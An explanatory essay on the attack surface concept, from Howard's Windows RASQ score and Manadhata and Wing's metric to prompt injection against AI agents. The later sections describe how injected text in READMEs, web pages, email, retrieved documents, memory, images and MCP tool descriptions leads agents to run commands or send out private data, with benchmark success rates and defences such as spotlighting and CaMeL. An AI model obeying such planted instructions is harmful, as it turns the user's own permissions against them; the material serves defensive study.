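# Attack surface as a concept for AI systems and LLM agents

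## What an attack surface is and how it has been measured

The attack surface of a computer system consists of the parts an attacker can use to send data in, get data out or cause an effect. On a web server, these include the network ports it listens on, the files it reads and the accounts it accepts. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes these parts as points on the boundary of a system or one of its components.

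Michael Howard, who worked on Windows security at Microsoft, introduced the idea in February 2003 in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*. He reasoned that programmers make mistakes, attackers invent methods that no reviewer could have looked for, and many customers never install patches. Software makers should therefore also reduce what they expose, because nobody can attack a feature that is not running. Howard put it more bluntly in *Attack Surface* (2004), arguing that all code has some chance of containing a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit), so only a system that runs no code is sure to be safe. Even code with no known flaws may be vulnerable to kinds of attack that emerge later. By Howard's account, integer overflows went from almost unheard of to the attack of the moment in four years.

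Researchers have since applied the concept to AI systems, which requires some additional terms. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it receives. Its context window is the text it reads at one time, including instructions, user messages and retrieved content. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or runs a command. Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and the model may follow that text as if it were an instruction from its operator or user, which is called prompt injection.

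### Howard's count of Windows features

Product teams at Microsoft wanted to know how much more secure their next release was than the one already on sale. Howard asked several security academics, but none could answer. The substitute measure was "attackability", the number of features open to attack, whether or not any of them has a flaw.

The resulting score, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ), is a weighted count. Howard examined past Windows vulnerabilities and identified 17 kinds of feature that had let attackers in, including open network sockets, background services, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone can modify. Each kind has a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing added three kinds for scripting engines and published the full calculation.

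For example, a service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4 to the sum if it is installed and not disabled, another 0.8 if it runs by default, and another 0.9 if it runs as administrator, for a maximum of 2.1. Moving a service with the maximum score to an ordinary account lowers its score to 1.2, and disabling it lowers the score to zero. An open socket adds 1.0, and a registry key (an entry in the Windows store of settings) that everyone has full control over adds 0.4.

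Using Howard's original list, Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half. Howard, Pincus and Wing then tried the longer list on machines they had locked down using Microsoft's security checklists, which tell administrators to disable services, remove unnecessary accounts and tighten permissions. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. The starting score for Windows 2000 is lower than Howard's even though the longer list counts three more kinds of item, so some counts or weights must have changed between the two publications. The scores were almost bound to fall, because the checklists remove things that the RASQ counts. A more informative result is that machines locked down this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server in 2001.

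The RASQ adds sockets, accounts and files together, and Howard and colleagues acknowledged that a sum of unlike units does not "type check". A system with fifty open sockets and no weak accounts could get the same score as one with fifty weak accounts and no open sockets, though their problems differ. They recommended comparing one kind of feature at a time. They also pointed out that the sum treats a socket opened by an administrator's service the same as any other socket, and that a low score applies only to the configuration that was measured. An owner who switches features on can end up with a system as exposed as an older one. They said it would be "a big mistake" to use the RASQ to rank Windows against Linux, because the relevant kinds of feature and the threats differ. Howard had already noted that a vendor could cheat by routing several functions through one counted point, which lowers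 the score without protecting anyone.

The 2003 paper also distinguished a flaw from the ways of reaching it, and that distinction outlasted the score. One of its examples is a February 2002 Microsoft bulletin about the Windows component that displays web pages, which failed to check the length of an embedded object. An attacker could exploit the mistake through a web page or through an email that the victim only previewed. Someone counting bugs would find one here, while someone analyzing the attack surface would find two channels, and an administrator can close either channel before anyone has found the bug.

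### Manadhata and Wing's metric

Howard based his list on past attacks on Windows and a good deal of intuition, so any other kind of system needed a new list. Pratyusa Manadhata, a student of Jeannette Wing's at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with her to derive the list from a program's structure instead. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is the fullest account of their work. An earlier technical report, *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), gives more of the measurements.

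They define the attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the methods (functions in the program's code) through which the system receives data from its environment or sends data out.
- C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, by which an attacker connects to the system.
- I is the set of untrusted data items: stored data, such as files, that both the attacker and the system can reach.

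A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system, and an indirect entry point if it receives that data through another method. For example, a web server's login function is a direct entry point, and the authentication routine it passes the password to is an indirect one.

This definition is exact enough to support a theorem. Manadhata and Wing model the system and everything around it, the attacker included, as automata that exchange inputs and outputs. A potential attack is any run of the whole in which the system takes an input or produces an output. Now suppose that system A has every entry point, exit point, channel and untrusted data item that system B has, plus at least one more, and that the two are otherwise alike. Then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A admits some that B does not:

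attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B)

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and a sceptic may think it adds little to them, but it does show in what sense a larger surface is worse. It applies only where one surface contains the other, as when a new version of a program adds a feature and removes none. Two rival products usually each have something the other lacks, so the result can't rank them.

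For such cases Manadhata and Wing need numbers, and they get them from the damage potential-effort ratio: the harm an attacker can do with a resource, divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege with which the code runs. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on the type of data. Effort depends in every case on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. Writing der for the ratio, the measurement consists of three separate sums:

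⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(d) over I ⟩

Keeping the three apart avoids adding methods to files, the fault that Howard and colleagues had found in their own total.

The researchers measured Courier and Cyrus, two open-source mail servers of similar size. They gave a 5 to code that runs as root, the all-powerful account on Unix systems, and a 3 to code that runs with an ordinary user's privilege. All of Cyrus runs under a special account that can read everybody's mail, which they gave a 4. They rated effort as 1 for a method that anyone can reach, 3 for one that requires a login, and 4 for one that requires an administrator's login.

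| Server | Privilege of the code | Who can reach it | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | anyone | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root | logged-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | ordinary user | logged-in users | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | anyone | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | anonymous users | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
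| Cyrus | special account | logged-in users | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | administrators | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |

Courier's score for methods is thus 45×(5/1) + 31×(5/3) + 141×(3/3) = 417.67, against 343.00 for Cyrus. More than half of Courier's score comes from the 45 entry and exit points where code running as root handles data from unauthenticated users, though these are only a fifth of the total. An engineer trying to reduce Courier's attack surface could start with them.

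Cyrus also does better on data items, with 66.50 against 72.13, while Courier does better on channels, with 2.25 against 3.25. Manadhata and colleagues name no overall winner, but say that an administrator worried about an intruder gaining control of the host should prefer Cyrus and one worried about open connections should prefer Courier.

### Assumptions and validation

Manadhata and Wing's metric uses no information about actual bugs. It treats every resource as exploitable, so it covers flaws that nobody has discovered yet, but it also counts a function that ten people have reviewed exactly as much as a careless one with the same privilege and access rights. A high score means that an attacker could probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities a program has with less effort and to greater effect, not that the program has many of them.

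The researchers acknowledge that the values 5, 4, 3 and 1 are judgements. For their second pair of programs, the file-transfer servers ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, Manadhata and colleagues varied the gap between successive levels of privilege and of access rights from 1 to 20 and recomputed the scores for methods. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scored lower than Wu-FTPD, at 349.7 against 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, it scored higher, at 1785.3 against 1672.1. The chosen values decide the ranking because the two programs have nearly the same number of entry and exit points. The order of the mail servers held under almost any choice because Courier has many more points. The 2007 report sensibly advises choosing a medium gap for privilege and a medium or large one for access rights, but the ranking of two close competitors is still a matter of opinion.

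The scores above also leave out indirect entry points, because the team found no tool that could automatically trace how data passes from one method to the next. A partial search in 2007 found eleven indirect entry points in Courier that run as root and that anyone can reach. By the same formula, they would add 55 to Courier's score of 417.67. As with the RASQ, the scores can be used only to compare similar systems in the same environment, so comparing Courier's score with a database's would be meaningless.

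To test the metric, the researchers drew on security bulletins, expert opinion and software patches. They collected 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006, which yielded 202 observations. Methods were listed as a resource used in the attack in all 202, channels in 170 and data items in 108. Severity ratings rose with higher privilege and fell with stricter access rights, as the metric requires. However, the ratings are Microsoft's own assessments of impact and difficulty, so the result shows agreement between two sets of expert judgements and uses no records of real attacks.

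The survey covered 20 experienced Linux administrators. Nineteen accepted methods as a dimension of the attack surface, 19 accepted channels and 17 accepted data. Fourteen agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. Only nine agreed that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential, and only nine agreed that a data item's type does, which the researchers called inconclusive. Some of those who did not agree argued that the harm depends on the method that processes the data, regardless of the container. According to the 2007 report, it may be better to give every channel and every data item the same damage potential.

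For their 2011 paper, Manadhata and Wing looked at patches. If the metric tracks security, a patch that repairs a vulnerability should tend to lower the score. A patch can do this only by removing an entry or exit point, a channel or a data item, or by changing a privilege or an access right. The score fell for 8 of 12 relevant patches to the Firefox browser and 7 of 10 to ProFTPD. This is encouraging, but the sample is only 22 patches from two programs, and about a third of them did not lower the score. None of these tests compared a program's score with the attacks it later suffered. The 2007 report lists that comparison as future work.

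### Reducing the surface in practice

Engineers adopted the idea without waiting for the metric to be validated. Howard's 2004 article sets three aims, which are running less code by default, letting fewer untrusted users reach the code that does run, and limiting the damage if someone exploits it. The working rule for the first aim is to turn off any feature that fewer than 80 percent of customers use. Microsoft turned off more than 20 services in Windows Server 2003 on this reasoning. The third aim applies least privilege, the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its current task needs.

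Howard acknowledges that reducing an attack surface can break features. When Microsoft reduced the exposure of Internet Explorer in Windows Server 2003, the Windows Update service stopped working and needed repair. The new firewall in Windows XP Service Pack 2 would have cut off home networks that share files and printers through one machine, so the engineers left the ports used for sharing open to the local network only. Such problems are easier to fix early, so Howard advised teams to count ports, services and accounts every week, compare the counts with a baseline, and ask for a reason whenever a count went up.

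Microsoft built attack surface analysis into its development process. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a design phase in which each team documents its attack surface and measures it as work goes on. Microsoft's *Appendix Q*, a later list for fast-moving projects, still requires the analysis. In the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for its web server, and the flaw was in a component that the default installation leaves out. Lipner and Howard caution that the samples are small. The same process also introduced threat modelling, code review and automated testing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the smaller attack surface.

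The Sasser worm offers a cleaner comparison, because the flaw stayed the same while access to it changed. Sasser exploited a buffer overflow behind a Windows interface for remote procedure calls (requests by which one machine runs a function on another). Anyone could call that interface on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 as part of attack surface reduction, and the worm did not affect that system. Manadhata and colleagues describe this case and report that a similar restriction kept another worm, Zotob, off Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. They call this evidence anecdotal, which is fair because the cases were picked after the fact, but the cases illustrate well how restricting access can stop an attack.

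Outside Microsoft, the idea spread mainly as a checklist. OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on web application security, tells developers to sort entry points into types and count each type. However, OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* (2015) says that an application's first web page opens up the attack surface significantly, while a second page of the same design technically enlarges it but adds no meaningful risk. It recommends a fresh assessment when a new type of entry point is added, such as a file upload. OWASP's *CRV2 ReducingAttSurf*, a draft guide for code reviewers, tells them to ask whether a change opens a port or accepts a new input, whether people without an account can reach it, and whether the same function could work with less exposure.

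### A phrase with many definitions

OWASP's cheat sheet counts an application's valuable data, and the code that protects it, as part of the attack surface. Howard's list includes neither as such. Such disagreements are common. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 459 of them (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. The share rises to about 77% if we exclude the 51 works the reviewers judged irrelevant after reading them in full. Another 86 cited someone else's definition, and 48 gave their own.

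Theisen and colleagues sorted the definitions cited in other papers into six themes, some of which are incompatible. In one, which matches Howard's usage, the attack surface is a list of features open to attack, however well made they are. In another, it is the set of vulnerabilities that a user can reach, so a system without vulnerabilities has no attack surface. In a third, it is the barriers that keep attackers out, such as firewalls. Fixing a vulnerability behind an open port therefore reduces the attack surface under the second definition but not under Howard's. They regard the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as canonical, but ask only that writers choose a definition suited to their field and cite it.

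## How untrusted text gets into an AI agent

Programmers can list a mail server's entry points because each one is a function in its code. An agent has such functions too, but the text passing through them can change what the agent does next, even when the code has no flaw. To steer an agent, an attacker needs only a way to get text into its context window. If the text arrives in content the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email, the attack is an indirect prompt injection.

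Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. The attack takes five steps:

1. The attacker adds a sentence to a software project's README file (its introductory page), telling AI systems to download and run a certain program.
2. A user asks the assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks the attacker's project and opens the README.
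3. The software around the model adds the README to the context window, which already holds the operator's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model continues the text. If it treats the attacker's sentence as part of the setup, it writes a command to fetch and run the program.
5. The software executes the command with the assistant's permissions.

The attacker never contacts the user, who may never look at the README. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, the file is an untrusted data item and the browsing tool is an entry point. The attacker has already chosen the command by step 5, and the harm it does depends on the assistant's permissions.

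### The first demonstrations

The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble disclosed it publicly on 22 September, after others had found it too. On 11 September, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. The model still followed the injected instruction when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

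The software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" a day later. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that companies were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

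*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a third party could attack someone else's session without writing to the model directly, by placing text where the model would read it. Bing Chat, an assistant built on GPT-4, could read the page a user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Text on that page could redirect the assistant, even if the text was invisible to the user. Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's code. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details, such as how to persuade the user.

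### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's post compared the new attack with SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database, and a poorly written program builds a command by pasting a user's text into a template. A user who types a quotation mark followed by a command can close the template's quoted text early, and the database then runs the extra command, which might delete a table. Both attacks work because instructions and data are mixed in the same text.

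Parameterized queries reliably prevent injection in databases. The program sends a command containing a placeholder and supplies the user's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. Willison hoped for a language model that would also accept instructions and data separately. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 variant with separate fields for the two, but Niel Thiart pointed out that instructions planted in the data field still worked. Separate fields do little good if the model reads both as the same kind of text. In April 2023, Willison added that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models then available.

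In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Engineers can enforce a separation between commands and values in a database because its engine processes them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so there is no such separation to enforce. Defenders who expect a complete fix may therefore trust a product that only makes attacks rarer. David C prefers to call the model a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage and avoid using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

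Because a language model works by predicting the next token, it has no enforced boundary between data and instructions. How often a well-trained model will mistake data for instructions can't be inferred from this and has to be measured.

The comparison also fails because people often want an agent to follow instructions it has retrieved, whereas a database never needs to obey the contents of a name field. In Dehghantanha's example, the user wants the assistant to carry out the setup steps in the README. A rule against following any instructions in the file would stop both the attack and the setup. The assistant has to judge which steps serve the user, and a parameterized query doesn't help with that.

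### Routes into the context window

The routes differ in who can write to them and how long the text lasts. Dehghantanha classifies persistence by where the text survives, such as a single session, a search index, the agent's memory or a software update channel.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long the text persists |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page the agent opens | One session in the agent, but the page can catch later visitors |
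| Email | Anyone who has the address | One session, or longer if the agent rereads the mailbox |
| Document in a searchable collection | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | Until someone removes it from the index |
| Image or audio | Anyone who can put a picture or recording where the agent will take it in | As long as the page or file that carries it |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose messages or documents the agent saves | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
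| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool's server or controls its updates | Every session in which the tool is connected |

An attacker can plant text on a web page and use search-engine tricks to help an agent find it. Email is more direct because the attacker chooses the recipient. Greshake and colleagues warned that an agent that both reads and sends email could pass the injected text on to other people's agents, like a computer worm. The first message can be short and direct the agent to a longer one elsewhere, which leaves a filter little to detect.

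*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tested seven agents on simulated food delivery, in-store and travel tasks. Text planted in the agent's surroundings, such as product descriptions, led Claude Haiku 4.5 to break a safety rule in 16% of in-store tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 14%. Rates rose above 80% for four of the agents when the attacker could alter tool results or the agent's governing instructions. Making those changes requires far more access than listing a product for sale, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean a greater danger.

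**Retrieved documents.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up passages relevant to a query and adds them to the context window. It turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. An attack using a poisoned document works only if the software selects text from that document and the text then changes the agent's behaviour.

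*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) describes AgentPoison, an attack that plants malicious entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Its designers used an optimization procedure to find a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve those entries. With fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned, retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time and the whole attack 62.6% of the time. Performance on ordinary queries fell by less than 1%, so the agent's owner would have little reason to suspect an attack. However, the trigger has to appear in the query, so the attacker must influence or predict what the user types.

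**Images and audio.** Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in an image in 2023. Later attacks need no legible words. Shahriar and colleagues describe one in which researchers shifted a web page's pixels by at most 16 steps on a 255-step colour scale, too little for a person to notice. The change steered five screenshot-reading agents more than 96% of the time. Another group put an altered patch in desktop wallpaper, and an agent picked it up during an unrelated task. Filters that inspect text can't catch either attack. Attackers can use recordings in a similar way against models that accept sound.

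**Memory.** Some agents save notes from past tasks and consult them later. In the MINJA attack, an outsider without permission to edit the memory can plant such notes by sending ordinary queries that induce the agent to record faulty reasoning. The agent then retrieves the record when another user brings a related task. Shahriar and colleagues report that 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded and that 76.8% of attacks achieved their final aim.

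**Tool descriptions.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each MCP server supplies plain-language descriptions of its tools, which the agent's software puts into the context window so the model can choose which tool to use. An attacker who hides instructions in a description can therefore influence the agent before it calls the tool.

The MCPTox benchmark measures this by planting instructions in tool descriptions from 45 real MCP servers, across 1,312 test cases. Shahriar and colleagues report that attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, refused in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models did worse, apparently because they were better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that this route works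 than of how vulnerable current products are.

Checking a tool's code before installing it may not reveal an attack. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of an email tool with identical code. One comes with written instructions to fill in a fixed template, and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message.

Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 papers by entry point, a term they use loosely for any channel through which an attack reaches the agent. A paper can count under several entry points. Conversational input, meaning the user's query and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), appears in 56.8% of the papers (about 42). Tool responses appear in 24 papers, observations of the agent's environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in 5. No paper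 covers attacks through the agent's reviews of its own work, which it also reads back as input. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that conversational input leads because it is the easiest to study, requiring no tools, memory or second agent. If so, the counts are a poor guide to where real attackers will concentrate.

### Teaching a model to tell instructions from data

Since the model has no built-in boundary, some developers have tried to train one into it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to give priority to the operator's instructions, then the user's, then those in text returned by tools, and to disregard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. They reported that resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. They also reported an improvement of over 30% in resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model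 to do what its safety training should make it refuse), although the training had not included any.

Another approach changes the text instead of the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) marked untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between its words or by encoding all of it. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, this method, called spotlighting, cut the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%.

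Both defences did well against attacks that their designers had collected beforehand, but real attackers can study a defence and revise their text until it works. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that tried this against eight defences for agents and got past all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same to twelve defences, including spotlighting. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These experimenters could make many attempts and see the results, which someone sending a single email to a stranger's agent may not be able to do. David C notes that an attacker who has to refine an attack on a live system leaves a trail of failed tool calls, which defenders can watch for.

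The instruction hierarchy has another weakness in agents, which Shahriar and colleagues attribute to its reliance on labels. Agent software often rewrites a user's request as a goal and places it in the system prompt, which gives the request the operator's rank even though the operator didn't write it. Tool results rank lowest, but the agent has to act on them to do its job, so the model can't simply ignore their contents.

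Plain warnings have achieved little since Goodside's first attempt. In a benchmark of 245 MCP tasks, adding safety instructions to the prompt lowered the attack success rate by only 1.22%, which was not statistically significant. Stronger defences can make an agent less useful. Shahriar and colleagues report this trade-off from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks such as managing email and online banking.

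### Injection rates in 2026

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, which appear below as failure rates.

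| Model | Report date | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
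| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on its route. GPT-6 Sol failed against about one indirect attack in 35, but only one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. A single robustness score for a model can therefore hide its weakest entry point.

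Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, but the rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict by how much. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The actual success rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But comparing system cards can be misleading. Opus 4.8 has a worse coding result than the older Opus 4.6, which may only mean that the later test was harder.

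The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents that Shahriar and colleagues describe, simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's task in at most 17%. WASP's creators called this "security by incompetence". It is a poor defence because agents that get better at their users' tasks will probably also get better at attackers' tasks.

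### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have used prompt injection against live systems since September 2022, when they targeted a Twitter bot, and David C writes that reports of attacks now appear regularly. Many of the best-documented cases are researchers' demonstrations. Shahriar and colleagues cite an attack called HOUYI that compromised 31 of 36 real applications, including the note-taking app Notion. Cross describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let injected text extract data without the user doing anything. Such findings show that the products were vulnerable, but they don't establish that criminals exploited them.

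Some people have planted hidden instructions for their own benefit. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding them in 17 research papers whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions, some in white text or tiny type, told AI reviewers to review the papers favourably.

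## What a manipulated agent can reach, and how to measure it

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, and the consequences depend on the agent's permissions. A manipulated agent is a confused deputy because it can open the victim's files or send email from the victim's account for an attacker who can't do so directly. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Norm Hardy.

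The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools its task requires. Iyer and Babu give the example of an agent asked to summarize an email. The task requires no tool for sending, forwarding or deleting, but conventional agent software fixes the list of tools at deployment and leaves them all available. When the agent opens an attacker's email, the only protection left is that the model may refuse to follow the attacker's instructions.

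### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination than alone. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

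The ways data can leave are easy to overlook. Any tool that makes a web request can send out stolen data in the URL, even if it only loads an image. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

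Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, though injection remained possible. These fixes don't protect people who connect tools from several vendors, because no vendor controls the combination. In a later case that Willison relays, the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. Google's programming tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a second agent browse to a malicious site.

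The trifecta covers data theft but not other damage. An attacker who wants an agent to delete a mailbox needs only untrusted content and a delete tool, so blocking every way the agent can send data out would not prevent the attack.

### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

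1. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognize the address, it can ask the user to approve.

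Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing it before the quarantined model reads the email. The text can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it by tracking where each value came from and checking the policy before using the value.

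The separation makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off all policies, so these losses came from the separation alone. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when it gets an unexpected result.

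Policies reduce task completion even further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo. Without policies, it completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies, it completed only 18 with either model, but it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

Few attacks succeeded even without policies. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack required a tool that the user's task would never need, so the program didn't include it. One exception was a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

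Garby and colleagues also built an agent whose planning model can approve a specific use of untrusted data before seeing that data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking can show that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use the details in that file.

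The tracking is hard to get right. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked even though it reveals that the balance is high.

A group of agents can still be attacked when each one is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, summarized them and pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted an instruction that had been hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents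 separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

### Counting the tools an agent can see

CaMeL limits how an agent can use its tools. Iyer and Babu's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, limits which tools the model can see at each step, and it comes with a measure of what remains visible. Each tool gets a risk level and a weight:

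- Low risk (0): the tool only reads or summarizes.
- Medium risk (1): it makes a reversible change to the user's own material.
- High risk (4): it does something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of value.

Iyer and Babu count the visible tools of medium or high risk and add up their weights. An email summarizer that can also draft (weight 1), send (4) and delete (4) emails has three risky tools and a weighted score of 9. If the software hides all three, both figures fall to zero, and the agent can still read and summarize.

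The weights are judgements, as they were for the mail servers. Iyer and Babu chose 4 so that one high-risk action would outweigh two medium-risk ones, although 3 would have been enough. Their two annotators disagreed about some labels, such as whether drafting an email is low or medium risk, and they settled each disagreement by using the higher risk level.

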